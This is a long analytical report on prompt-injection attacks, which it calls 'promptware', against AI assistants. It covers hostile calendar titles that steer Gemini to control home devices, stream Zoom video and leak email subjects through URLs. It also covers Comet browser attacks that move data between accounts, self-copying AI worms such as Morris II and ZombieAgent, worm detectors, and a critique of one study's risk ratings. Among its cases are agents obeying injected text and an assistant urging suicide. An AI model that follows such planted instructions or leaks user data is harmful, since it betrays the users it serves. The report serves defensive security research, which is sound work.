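Since updates in May 2026, users have been able to lower the blinds, dim the lights, set a timer and start a podcast with a single sentence. They can also have a camera trigger other devices when it detects something they have described in plain language, such as a delivery or a raccoon near the bins. Strangers control some of what appears in front of an outdoor camera, so they might set off such an automation on purpose. This is a narrower risk than a planted instruction that can name any device, because the stranger could trigger only the actions that the owner had already attached to that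 event.

Amazon's Alexa has similar limits on dangerous actions. When Amazon first let it unlock doors, Consumer Reports reported that the feature was off by default and that users had to speak a PIN each time. Alarm.com, a security company, requires a four-digit PIN to unlock a door, open the garage or disarm the alarm through its Alexa add-on (*Alarm.com Skill Enable secure commands*). The Consumer Reports article predates Alexa+, the version that Amazon rebuilt around language models, and Alarm.com's rule applies only to its own add-on, so neither source shows what Alexa+ may do with other devices.

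### Cars and robots

Nassi and colleagues warn that the potential harm will grow as companies put language models into self-driving cars and humanoid robots. They hope their study will do for AI assistants what a remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee did for connected cars in 2015. The Jeep attack did not involve a language model, and their experiments included neither a vehicle nor a humanoid robot. None of their 14 scenarios reaches the most serious level of physical harm on their scale, a threat to life, for which their example is the hijacking of a moving car.

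Some Alexa add-ons can unlock a car or disarm its alarm. Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires them to ask for a PIN or a one-time password. An injected instruction to unlock a car would therefore face the same kind of check as one to unlock a front door. This check would not work for steering, because a driver cannot enter a PIN for every turn.

Language models can now control robots, so that part of the warning no longer depends on future technology. It is still a forecast in the Gemini study, because raising shutters in an apartment does not show that a planted sentence could redirect a walking robot. If it could, the consequences would be harder to contain. The researchers suggest a countdown with a cancel button before an assistant acts, which would give someone time to stop a shutter, but a robot carrying a hot pan may not be able to wait safely.

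## Launching other apps and moving between applications

On an Android phone, a hostile calendar title could also make Gemini open other apps. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated this automatic app invocation by having the Utilities agent start the phone's browser and Zoom.

Someone who makes video calls has usually let Zoom use the camera and microphone, and that permission lasts between calls. Gemini only had to open a link to a Zoom meeting. Android can pass such links to the Zoom app, which then uses the camera itself, so Gemini did not need camera access.

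The attack relied on Android to launch the other app, and it also needed Gemini's Utilities agent. According to an older version of Google's help page, this agent was available only in the Gemini app on Android devices, so a hostile title could not call it in the iPhone or web versions. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Utilities’ Extension for phone control* (2024) reported that Google began releasing the agent in November 2024, about three months before the researchers sent Google their findings.

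### A download and a rough location

The calendar attacks followed the same sequence as the boiler attack. In one demonstration, a single event title caused the Utilities agent to open a web page the researchers controlled after the user said thanks. Websites receive each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and the researchers used it to look up the phone's location. The same page also started downloading a file.

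Nassi and colleagues say the location is accurate only to a neighbourhood or town. A phone on a mobile network can even appear to be in another city. A boss or spouse probably already knows which town the victim lives in, but might still learn something from the IP address, such as whether the phone is on the home Wi-Fi.

The download is also a limited result, because the paper reports only that it began, not that anyone opened the file or that the file affected the phone. An attacker who wanted to install ordinary malware would still have to get the victim to run it.

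According to Google's current help page, Gemini can't find and open specific pages on a website. That limit would not have helped here, because the hostile title supplied the address and Gemini didn't have to find it.

### A Zoom call the user did not join

In the second demonstration, the event title contained a link to a Zoom meeting the researchers were running. After the user said thanks, the Utilities agent opened the link, Zoom joined the meeting, and the researchers could see the user through the phone's camera. They repeated the attack with an email subject instead of the event title.

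The victim must have Zoom installed and have given it access to the camera. Zoom's settings, which the paper does not discuss, can also affect whether the video starts without another tap. Many people will meet these conditions because they use Zoom for work, but the demonstration doesn't show that every Android phone with Gemini was vulnerable.

### Meeting titles and an email subject

Attackers can also use the browser to send data out of the phone. As in Rehberger's attack on the ChatGPT app, the private information is part of a web address, which the attacker's server records.

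Nassi and colleagues used two invitations to steal meeting titles this way. One made Gemini add a link to its answer and put the titles of the day's events in the link's address. The other made the Utilities agent open that link after the user thanked Gemini. The researchers' server recorded six titles from a test calendar, including "secret meeting".

The email version needed only one message. The user asked about recent mail, and the hostile subject line made Gemini list the subjects of other emails and build a link containing one of those subjects. When the user said thanks, the browser opened the link, which sent that subject to the server.

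Tom's Guide's *Google Calendar bug uses Gemini to take over smart home devices* describes the stolen data as including "email content", which is broader than what the paper documents. The researchers did get data out of the mailbox, but the request they recorded contained only the subject of one email. A subject can still be sensitive, since some services put sign-in codes there, and Gemini's Gmail agent could read whole messages.

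### What the user could notice

Each of these attacks produced signs that the user could see. The browser or Zoom opened on the screen just after the user thanked Gemini. In the thefts, Gemini's answer included a strange link containing the stolen words, and in the email case the answer also showed a line of instructions addressed to Gemini.

How much noticing helps depends on the attack. A user who sees Zoom open can leave the meeting to limit what the attacker sees, but by the time the user sees the browser open, the request for the page has already sent the address. The link appears earlier, while the user can still close the conversation, but only someone who reads the whole answer will notice it. SafeBreach points out that people tend to use the voice assistant when they can't hold the phone, such as while driving, and they may not look at the screen at all.

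### Apps that Gemini can operate

In the 2025 attacks, Gemini could open an app but could not control what happened inside it, so the attacker depended on what the app did with the link. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes a newer test feature, screen automation, in which Gemini reads another app's screen and taps its buttons to book a ride or fill a grocery basket. It works with selected apps on the Pixel 10, the Pixel 10 Pro models and the Galaxy S26 series, for adults in the United States and, on the Samsung phones, Korea.

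Google warns that hostile text in an app, a website or an email could make the feature place an order, change a delivery address or send messages. Its safeguards include handing control back to the user for passwords and payments, asking before sending a message, and limiting Gemini to the apps the task needs. The last safeguard applies directly to launching other apps, because a request to order pizza would give Gemini no reason to open Zoom. It helps less when the hostile text and the harmful action are in the same app.

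Google also says the most important protection is for the user to monitor the task. But Gemini keeps working in the background after the user closes the chat, and much of the appeal is that the user doesn't have to watch.

### What lateral movement means

In ordinary computer security, lateral movement is the spread of an attack from the first compromised machine to others. An intruder may infect an employee's laptop, find a password on it and use that password to enter the company's file server. Each move requires a stolen password, a software flaw or a trusted connection between machines.

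Promptware can often do without these because the assistant already has the connections. The boundary it crosses can lie in different places:

| Movement between | Example | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in one assistant | A calendar title leads to a command to the boiler | The orchestrator can call both agents |
| Applications on one device | A calendar title starts a Zoom call | The operating system lets the assistant open apps |
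| Online services | Text on GitHub leads to email in Gmail | The assistant can use the user's account on both |

Brodt and colleagues treat the first two as movement on the device. Their off-device category covers spread between users and between applications that pass data to one another, including attacks that copy themselves. They class the GitHub example as movement between applications, but it doesn't require a second infected assistant because a single assistant visits both sites.

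### From a GitHub issue to Gmail

Perplexity's Comet browser has a built-in assistant that reads pages and acts on them. In *IdentityMesh*, Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg (2025) attacked it through a GitHub issue, a post reporting a software problem. They disguised their instructions as steps for fixing the problem.

When a developer reviewed the issue in Comet, the assistant treated the steps as part of the work. It went to Gmail, where the developer was already signed in, and read the latest email. Then it returned to GitHub, posted the email as a public comment and marked the issue as resolved.

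The original report came out on 30 July, shortly before the August date in the survey by Brodt and colleagues. The phishing they list among the results involves a different system, a company's own support agent that passes an attacker's link to staff on Slack. The report includes no success rate and no reply from Perplexity. Its authors work for Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems.

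Other tests make the result credible. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to examine Comet before its launch, and the firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that four injection techniques could extract private information from Gmail. Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that a Reddit post could lead Comet to the user's email address and then to an account-recovery code in Gmail. According to Willison, Perplexity tried to fix the problem, but Brave later reported that the fixes had been defeated.

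### Why separate sign-ins do not help

A hostile website normally can't use a visitor's other accounts. A GitHub password does not open Gmail, and the browser normally prevents code on a GitHub page from reading a Gmail tab. These barriers don't stop Comet's assistant, because it acts with the visitor's sessions and can copy an email into a GitHub comment just as the visitor could.

Gmail receives a request to read an email, sent from the developer's browser with a valid sign-in. GitHub receives a comment from the same signed-in developer. The developer is allowed to take both actions, but never agreed to move the email from one site to the other. Neither site handles the whole transfer, so neither can easily check it. *IdentityMesh* is named after this merging of separate accounts into what is effectively one identity.

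Services email recovery codes like the one in Brave's attack on the assumption that only the account's owner can read the mailbox. If an assistant can also read it and a stranger can direct the assistant, having the code no longer proves that someone owns the account.

Lanyado and colleagues recommend giving each agent one narrow identity instead of access to all the user's accounts. They concede that this doesn't always work. For example, a support worker's assistant needs the ticket system, internal documents, Slack and GitHub to answer customers. If separate agents handled those services, the worker would have to carry information between them, or the agents would have to exchange it, which would weaken the boundary between them again.

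### PleaseFix, 2026

In March 2026 the security company Zenity published a group of weaknesses in Comet and similar browsers, which it called PleaseFix. One attack used a calendar invitation to steal files from the user's own computer. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* lists passwords and access keys for a company's cloud services among the files at risk. An attacker could use the stolen keys to get into other systems by conventional means. The agent's actions would mostly look legitimate in the company's logs. The user would also notice little. TechIntelPro reports that the assistant returned a normal answer while the data leaked.

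Another attack used the password manager 1Password, which the user had allowed the assistant to work with. The hostile text steered the assistant rather than breaking into 1Password itself, and Zenity says that an attacker could take individual passwords or the whole 1Password account. Because a password manager stores the passwords for a person's other services, the attacker could also get into accounts that the user had never connected to the assistant.

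Perplexity fixed the underlying problem before publication, and 1Password attributed it to Comet's design. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, told reporters: "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems." Perplexity's fix suggests that these particular attacks depended on a fixable flaw. Comet's history supports Bargury's wider claim better, because researchers kept finding new ways to use a stranger's text to reach private data.

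### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that such thefts require three conditions: the assistant reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can send data out. An attacker can then write text that makes the assistant fetch the data and send it. Removing any one condition prevents the theft, even if the model still obeys the text.

The Gemini email demonstration met the first two conditions through the inbox, which contained both the attacker's subject line and private ones. The user's request for recent mail brought them into the context together. Gemini could not have read the user's email without meeting both conditions. The Utilities agent provided a way to send data out by opening a web address.

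A way to send data out was therefore the only condition the user could remove and still have Gemini read the mail. Disconnecting the Utilities agent would have been a modest inconvenience, since the user would have had to open links by hand. But it would not have been quite enough, because the link was also in Gemini's answer, and a user who tapped it would have sent the same data.

In Miggo's attack, made public in January 2026, Gemini wrote private meeting details into a calendar event's description. Dataconomy notes that in many companies the other participants could read that description, so the data could leak without being sent through a web address.

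| Case | Untrusted content | Private data | Way out | A condition to remove, and the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IdentityMesh | GitHub issue | Latest email | Public GitHub comment | Private data: sign out of Gmail in Comet and lose its help with mail |
| PleaseFix, files | Calendar invitation | Files on the computer | The browser's web access | Private data: block local files and attach each one by hand |
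| PleaseFix, passwords | Text the assistant reads during a task | Passwords in 1Password | The browser's web access | Private data: approve each use of a password, which slows every sign-in |
| Miggo's Gemini attack | Invitation description | Details of other meetings | Event description that others can read | Way out: stop Gemini from writing events and enter them by hand |

Some of these restrictions interfere with tasks that people do constantly. A browser assistant can't avoid untrusted content, because its purpose is to read strangers' pages. Signing out of Gmail would have protected the developer in the IdentityMesh case, but it would also have prevented the assistant from finding an email about the bug. Requiring the developer's approval before the assistant posts a public comment would cause less disruption, provided the developer reads the comment before approving it.

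The changes made after PleaseFix follow the same logic. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Perplexity added stricter confirmations and let companies switch off the agent on chosen sites. 1Password added options to disable automatic sign-in and require approval before filling in a password. Switching off the agent on a company's webmail protects the mail there, but employees must then read and answer it themselves.

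Willison observes that vendors usually respond to a reported data theft by blocking the route the data took out. They can do this for products they control, but not for a user who combines tools from several suppliers, where one tool may read private files and another may post to the web. A single tool can even have all three abilities that such a theft requires, as a GitHub connector did when it could read public issues, read private code and publish changes.

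The trifecta explains theft better than it explains promptware in general. Opening a shutter requires untrusted text and a tool, but no private data and no way to send anything. The location attack needed no access to stored data either, because connecting revealed the IP address. In the Zoom attack, the video never passed through Gemini's context, and Zoom supplied both the private data and the way to send it.

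SafeBreach's later work on Gemini illustrates the difference. After the calendar study, Google made Gemini check web addresses before opening them, and SafeBreach found that Gemini also seemed to refuse addresses with data attached. The new attack through phone notifications could still open a page, reveal a rough location and start a Zoom stream, until Google blocked it. SafeBreach does not list the theft of meeting titles or email subjects among its repeated results. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside their tests.

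## Spread from one user or system to another

The attacks on Gemini and Comet each ended with one victim. Promptware can spread to other users when an assistant both reads incoming messages and writes outgoing ones. The hostile text includes an instruction to copy all of that text into whatever the model writes. The user sends the message, the recipient's assistant reads the copy, and the process repeats. A program that spreads by copying itself is called a worm.

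Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, divide such a text into three parts: a jailbreak j, an instruction r to reproduce the text, and an instruction m to do something harmful. If G is the model and ‖ joins two pieces of text, the worm needs

G(j ‖ r ‖ m) → j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p

where p is the result of the harmful task, such as a list of private details. Because the output contains the whole input, the next model that reads it can reproduce it again.

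### When the spread grows and when it dies out

Let n be the number of messages that a compromised user sends with the assistant's help before someone removes the hostile text or fixes the product. Let s be the share of those messages that compromise someone new. On average, each compromised user then compromises R others, where

R = n × s

The figures in this table are illustrative and start from ten compromised users.

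| Messages per user (n) | Share that succeed (s) | R | New victims in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 2 | 320 |
| 20 | 5% | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The worm keeps growing when R is above 1, until few unreached people remain. If R is below 1, each round adds fewer users than the last, and the total approaches 10 ÷ (1 − R), or about 17 users in the bottom row.

The share s depends on several conditions. Suppose the assistant brings up the hostile text for 40% of messages and always copies it, half of users send the draft without noticing, and half of recipients have a vulnerable assistant. Multiplying these gives an s of 10%, as in the top row. If only one recipient in ten has a vulnerable assistant, s falls to 2% and the worm dies out, even though the hostile text works as well as before.

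### The first demonstration

Cohen and colleagues called their worm Morris II, after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. They built their own email assistant and kept the tests in a laboratory to avoid releasing a worm. The assistant stored every email. To write a new one, it retrieved the stored emails most similar to the task and put them in the model's context. A hostile email therefore did nothing on arrival and spread only when the assistant later retrieved it for another message.

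In the March 2024 version of the study, Cohen and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Gemini Pro on 50 emails from one researcher's account. Retrieving more emails made the assistant more likely to pick up the hostile text, but made Gemini less likely to carry out its instructions. With 5 to 15 emails in its context, Gemini copied the hostile text every time it was there, but the assistant retrieved it for only 5% to 10% of incoming messages. With 35 or more, the assistant retrieved it at least 65% of the time, but Gemini copied it and leaked data in at most 30% of those cases. The worm spread fastest when the assistant retrieved between 15 and 35 emails. The researchers also tested a variant that hid the instruction in an image and made the assistant forward it without waiting for another message.

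A revised version from January 2025 used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails became public. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 3,000 drafts. With 20 emails in the context, about 20% of replies and expanded drafts contained both the hostile text and private data. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote an email from only a subject line. Cohen and colleagues concluded that about one in every five emails would spread the worm to a new user.

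They also simulated 50 chains of 20 people to see how long the text would keep spreading once retrieved. It copied itself and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh person. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on the size of the context. In a separate comparison of models, the rate stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but dropped to 64% by the twentieth person with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

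The one-in-five figure probably overstates the danger to a real mailbox. Each test mailbox held 101 emails, so a context of 20 emails included about a fifth of them, while most people have thousands. The hostile email also began with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron, which made it resemble the company's mail. The simulation assumed that every recipient had the same assistant and that users sent the drafts. However, counting only exact copies tended to lower the figure, because a reworded copy that still worked counted as a failure.

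The stolen data went to whoever the user was writing to, not to the attacker, so the researchers present the attack as a way to embarrass people. Some of the data was also wrong. In a test that collected only email addresses, Gemini made up about a quarter of them, often by guessing from a person's name.

Later work has repeated the attack and raised the estimate of how fast it spreads. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reproduced the worm with Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024. Cohen (2025), in *Here Comes the AI Worm*, summarises a conference version in which each compromised user compromises 20 more within one to three days. At the earlier rate, that would take 100 emails to different people with vulnerable assistants, so the new figure implies a higher success rate, several recipients per email or users who send many emails. The figure is still a laboratory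 result, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the research as evidence that such a worm is feasible, not that one has spread through public email.

### The detector and its errors

Cohen and colleagues proposed a detector called the Virtual Donkey, which relies on the fact that the worm must copy itself. It compares each draft with the emails the assistant retrieved, using three standard measures of word overlap, and warns the user if the match is suspiciously close. In their tests, it caught every worm and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless drafts. For the 2025 version, the code page of *Here Comes the AI Worm* gives a false alarm rate of 1.7% and a delay of at most 38 milliseconds.

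The detector performed well on unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmful tasks but worse on a collection of Hillary Clinton's emails. The researchers did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked, and they acknowledged that such an attacker might get past it.

In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a later public version of the detector on reworded attacks. The hostile text asked an email agent to add seven to a ticket number and pass the procedure on. Xiao counted a copy as working only if the next two agents both did the sum with new numbers. The detector missed 8 of the 19 working copies and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. Raising the threshold cut the false alarms to 15, but the detector then caught only one working copy.

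The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. The detector raised no false alarms on Xiao's 48 ordinary acknowledgements, which are closest to the harmless emails in the original tests. Its false alarms came mainly when the user had asked the agent to quote a message or reuse a template, and so wanted a high overlap. Rewording can cause the detector to miss an attack, because it lowers the overlap while leaving the instruction intact.

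GPT-6 Luna produced all 19 working copies, in 72 attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol did not pass on the attack in any of another 72. These results show how much the spread can depend on which model the recipient's assistant uses. They do not prove that Sol is immune, because Xiao had not tuned the attacks to it.

### The worm that nobody ran on Gemini

The 2025 Gemini study includes a worm among its 14 scenarios, but Nassi and colleagues did not run it. They argued, based on their email theft demonstration, that an attacker could build one. Gemini would collect the addresses of the user's contacts and send them to the attacker's server through the browser. Those contacts would then receive emails containing the same hostile text.

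That demonstration did not collect any addresses or send any mail, but the paper still counts the worm as demonstrated and rates its risk as critical, using a likelihood score that does not account for the extra steps. The paper also does not say clearly whether Gemini or the attacker's server would write and send the new emails. If the server did, Gemini would not need permission to send mail, but the messages would come from the attacker's account rather than from someone the recipient knew.

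### ZombieAgent

In January, Radware (2026) described a similar design for ChatGPT called ZombieAgent, which could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory. The attack began with a hostile email that took effect when the user asked ChatGPT to go through the inbox. According to BeyondMachines, the text made ChatGPT collect the first ten addresses it found there and send them to the attacker's server, which automatically emailed the same text to each address.

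With ten messages per victim, the worm would grow only if more than one recipient in ten had ChatGPT read the email before a fix arrived. Radware does not report how many would. It says in its announcement that one email "could" start a worm-like campaign inside a company, but it gives no measurements of spread.

OpenAI's fix removed the route to the server. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* explains that ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a well-known public index or the user typed it into the chat. The server therefore can't collect the email addresses it needs to send messages to new people. According to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* (2026), Radware reported the attack to OpenAI in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December.

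### Worms among coding agents

Programmers share code through repositories, project folders that others can copy and update. Many now use AI agents that read those files and run commands. Repositories suit a worm better than email does, because coding agents can often act without a person's approval.

In 2025 Johann Rehberger built a worm that could spread between developers' AI agents through code repositories, and described it in Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper*. When a developer's agent read hostile text in a repository, it downloaded and ran Rehberger's program. The program looked for the developer's other repositories, added the hostile text to them and uploaded the changes to GitHub, where another developer's agent could read the text.

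Rehberger wanted one text to work on four products: GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro. Each had a different flaw, so the text contained separate instructions for each. Unlike in Morris II, an ordinary program copied the text, so the attack had to work on each model only once and did not depend on the model reproducing the text accurately. Rehberger added a safety switch that made the program ask for his approval before it changed a repository. He reported no success rate, and the companies had fixed all the flaws by the time he published.

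*AgentWorm* (2026) measured how hostile text spreads when agents pass it on, in 2,250 trials across several models. Once the text was in an agent's configuration file, the agent never removed it, but the attack could still fail. Kimi K2.5 saved the text in 65% of trials and then often refused to run the commands after a restart. With one delivery method, agents changed the text's meaning as they rewrote it. The text survived each step 74% of the time, and chains lasted three steps on average. A worm that sends many copies at once can survive such losses because it does not depend on any single chain. Attackers may also be able to reduce these losses. According to Xiao, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) presents hostile text designed to keep working after agents summarise or paraphrase it.

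*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes another kind of "AI worm", in which the attacker's own language model analyzes each machine on a network to find a way to break in. The researchers ran it in a contained virtual network. This worm isn't promptware as this report uses the term, because it doesn't need to deceive the victim's assistant.

### Cases outside research

On 3 June 2026, a real worm called Miasma reached coding agents. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) reports that the worm published 57 malicious packages on npm, a library of shared code, and uploaded itself directly to GitHub repositories. Falcon Internet, a hosting company, advised developers to look for unexplained configuration files for Claude, Gemini and the code editor Cursor.

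Miasma is the closest case to a promptware worm in public use, but it may not be one. Some configuration files contain instructions for the model to read, while others contain settings that make the software run a command directly. A worm that relies on such settings exploits the agent's software and does not need the model to follow instructions.

A smaller case fits the definition better, but the evidence for it is weaker. *We Found a Self-Replicating AI Agent Virus*, by Mycel Network, describes a public repository presented as a way for coding agents to coordinate. Its text reportedly told agents to embed hidden instructions in all the code they wrote afterwards, so that the next agent would do the same. The repository had ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and one copy made by another user, which does not suggest that it had spread far.

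### What has held these worms back

A worm needs many recipients with the same weakness, but assistants differ in which model they use, what they store and what they may do. Rehberger had to combine four attacks to cover four products. An attack on only one product misses every recipient who uses something else. This variety gives less protection as a few assistants become standard, especially inside a company where everyone has the same one.

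Requiring users to approve replies before they are sent also lowers the attack's success rate, but assistants that reply automatically lack this check. Morris II added a long block of strange instructions and a list of private details to an otherwise normal reply, and anyone who read the draft would probably notice them. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the instructions invisible, but the private details would still be visible. A worm that only added an advertising link would be easier to miss.

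The effect of spam filters is uncertain. The Morris II simulation passed text directly between test mailboxes, so it did not measure what a large mail provider would block. Such a provider could notice the same odd paragraph appearing in many mailboxes, but it would have more trouble detecting reworded copies or replies between people who write to each other regularly. An assistant that stores mail only from known senders might keep out the attacker's first email but accept later copies from colleagues and friends.

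Central fixes are probably the strongest limit on worms that target hosted assistants. When OpenAI changes how ChatGPT handles links, the change reaches every user without anyone installing an update, and it can stop a worm even while copies of the hostile email remain in inboxes. But these fixes can be slow. OpenAI took about three months to fix ZombieAgent, and Google asked Nassi and colleagues for 90 days, while the 2025 worm study estimates that each victim would compromise 20 others within three days. Both companies were responding to private reports and would presumably move faster during an outbreak. Coding agents that run on a developer's own machine are harder to protect this way, because a fix may not take effect until the developer installs it.

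## How large the risk is

Nassi and colleagues gave the worm, which they had only described, the same risk rating as the live video stream they had obtained. Both ratings come from a threat analysis and risk assessment, a procedure organisations use to list what could go wrong and decide what to deal with first. Nassi and colleagues adapted theirs from ISO/SAE 21434, a car cybersecurity standard.

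The paper assesses the risk to a private person who uses Gemini to read email, arrange meetings and control appliances at home. The things to protect include the user's data, apps and devices, as well as what the paper calls the user's "mode and mood", which covers their location, what a camera would show at that moment, and their mental state. If the assistant reads an insult aloud, that can therefore count as a safety problem.

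### Rating the harm

For each scenario, the researchers rated four kinds of harm on five levels:

| Level | Financial | Operational | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No loss | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Under $100 | Easy to reverse | Slight effect on mental health | Loss of data that is not sensitive |
| Moderate | Under $1,000 | Takes some effort to reverse | Significant effect on mental health, or a negligible one on the home | Location to a neighbourhood or town |
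| Severe | Under $10,000 | Takes significant effort to reverse | Effect on the home that could lead to further harm | Loss of important data, such as calendar events |
| Critical | Over $10,000 | Loss of a capability, such as control of an account | Threat to life | Loss of sensitive data, such as emails, or live recording |

The overall impact is the worst of the four ratings:

impact = max(financial, operational, safety, privacy)

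Under this rule, three harmless ratings can't offset a serious one, but a single disputed rating can decide the result. In every scenario that the researchers placed at high risk or above, the impact was set by a privacy or safety rating, never a financial one.

### Rating the likelihood

The likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. A higher score means an easier attack.

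| Factor | What scores 3 | What scores 0 | Typical Gemini attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | Tools that only major attackers own | 3 |
| Expertise | A basic understanding of computers | A team of data scientists | 2 |
| Opportunity | Possible at any time | Possible about once a year | 3 |
| Knowledge | Nothing, or public information | How the assistant works internally | 2 |
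| Preparation time | Less than a day | Up to a year | 3 |
| User interaction | None | Extensive, such as typing in personal details | 2 |

The typical attack loses a point for expertise because the researchers assume someone with a computing degree. It loses another because the attacker must know the victim's email address, and a third because the victim must ask about meetings or mail. The average is

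(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", 1.8 up to 2.4 as "likely", 1.2 up to 1.8 as "moderately likely", 0.6 up to 1.2 as "unlikely", and anything below 0.6 as "very unlikely".

Phishing gets 0 for user interaction because the victim has to type in a password or card number. Its scores average 2.17 (13 ÷ 6), which makes it "likely". Every other scenario gets the typical scores, so likelihood barely affects the study's ranking.

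The paper's summary table appears to give knowledge a score of 3, but the text describes a 2. The higher score would raise the averages to 2.67 and 2.33 without changing either label. Both scores are defensible because many people's email addresses are easy to find online.

### Combining the two

A matrix then converts impact and likelihood into a level of risk:

| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
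|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

Nassi and colleagues describe this step as multiplication, but the impact levels have no numeric values, so they looked up each result in the matrix.

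For example, the researchers rate the financial impact of the opened window as negligible and the operational impact as minor, since the user can close it. They rate the safety impact as severe because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy impact as critical because someone could photograph the user at home. The overall impact is the worst of these ratings, which is critical. Combined with a likelihood of 2.5, this makes the risk critical.

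The privacy rating is the most doubtful step. On the researchers' scale, a critical privacy impact means an attacker obtains sensitive data or records the user live. Opening a window allows neither unless someone is outside with a camera at the right moment. Without the privacy rating, the safety rating would set the impact at severe, and the risk would be very high. The safety rating would also be harder to justify if the researchers raised only shutters, as Wired described.

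### The results for all 14 scenarios

| Scenario | Rating that sets the impact | Overall impact | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive speech | Safety | Moderate | Very likely | High |
| Spam | Safety | Minor | Very likely | Medium |
| Phishing | Privacy | Critical | Likely | Very high |
| Disinformation through memory | None above negligible | Negligible | Very likely | Low |
| Deleting or adding an event | Operational | Minor | Very likely | Medium |
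| Opening a window | Privacy | Critical | Very likely | Critical |
| Starting the boiler | Safety | Moderate | Very likely | High |
| Switching lights on or off | Safety | Moderate | Very likely | High |
| Downloading a file | Operational | Minor | Very likely | Medium |
| Finding the user's rough location | Privacy | Moderate | Very likely | High |
| Streaming video through Zoom | Privacy | Critical | Very likely | Critical |
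| Stealing meeting titles | Privacy | Severe | Very likely | Very high |
| Stealing emails | Privacy | Critical | Very likely | Critical |
| Worm | Privacy | Critical | Very likely | Critical |

The paper rates disinformation inconsistently. The text rates its safety impact as minor, and the rating scale gives disinformation as an example of a minor effect on mental health. But the summary table lists the impact as "negligible", which lowers the risk from medium to low.

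The low rating is also odd because the memory attack lasts beyond the session, while the higher-rated spam attack does not. None of the four impact scales measures how long the harm lasts.

The risk rating for the file download may instead be too low. The summary table appears to rate the download's safety impact as moderate but its overall impact as minor. Under the worst-rating rule, the overall impact would be moderate and the risk high. The text gives no impact rating for the download to check this against.

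Some ratings are based on what an attack could achieve rather than what the demonstration did. The researchers rate the email theft as critical because emails are sensitive, although their server received only the subject line of one email.

### Where the 73% comes from

According to the study's abstract, 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. The text lists four critical risks, two very high and four high, which is 10 of the 14 threats, or 71%.

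The paper does not show how the researchers calculated the 73% figure. They demonstrated the Zoom attack through both an invitation and an email, and the summary table lists the two routes separately. The figure probably comes from counting these as two threats, which gives 11 of 15. The researchers did not run the phishing, disinformation and worm scenarios themselves. Leaving these out gives 8 of 11, which also rounds to 73%, so they do not inflate the headline figure.

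A difference of two percentage points matters little. The choice of impact ratings can change the result much more:

| Assumption | Scenarios rated high or above | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The list as published | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| One point less for likelihood in every scenario | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Moderate impact for the file download | 11 of 14 | 79% |
| Minor impact for the boiler and lights | 8 of 14 | 57% |

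One could take a point off the likelihood because many of the attacks require the user to thank Gemini as well as ask it a question. The typical average would then fall to 2.33, or "likely". The critical risks would become very high and the theft of meeting titles would drop to high, but no scenario would leave the top group. The boiler and lights would each have to lose five of their 15 points to fall to medium this way.

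A single change to their impact rating has the same effect. The boiler and the lights are high risks only because even a "negligibly affected" home counts as a moderate impact on the safety scale. The researchers rate the operational and financial impact of both as minor. Many people would probably rate the safety impact as minor too, which would make the risk medium.

The same safety level includes the abusive speech, in which the assistant urged the user to commit suicide. For a user already in distress, that could be far more dangerous than the lights going off. The scale doesn't account for who is listening, so it rates both as high risks.

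Nassi and colleagues assigned all the scores themselves and report no check by outside raters. They also chose which scenarios to include and how finely to divide them. Counting the window, boiler and lights as one home-control scenario, for example, would give 8 of 12, or 67%. The 73% is a share of the researchers' list, not a Gemini user's chance of serious harm.

### Easy attacks and frequent attacks

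The paper labels its likelihood scale "Likelihood/Practicality", and "practicality" is the more accurate word because all six factors concern how hard an attack is to carry out. "Very likely" means that someone with a laptop, a computing degree and the victim's email address could prepare the attack in less than a day, whether or not anyone ever tries it.

This emphasis suits the researchers' purpose, which was to challenge the industry's belief that attacks on AI products require machine-learning experts, expensive hardware or access to the model's internals. Their demonstrations refute that belief for the Gemini of early 2025. But they acknowledge that companies also see the risk as low because such attacks had rarely occurred outside research, and the likelihood score does not address that reason.

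Estimating the expected harm to a user over a year would require something closer to

expected harm = A × s × H

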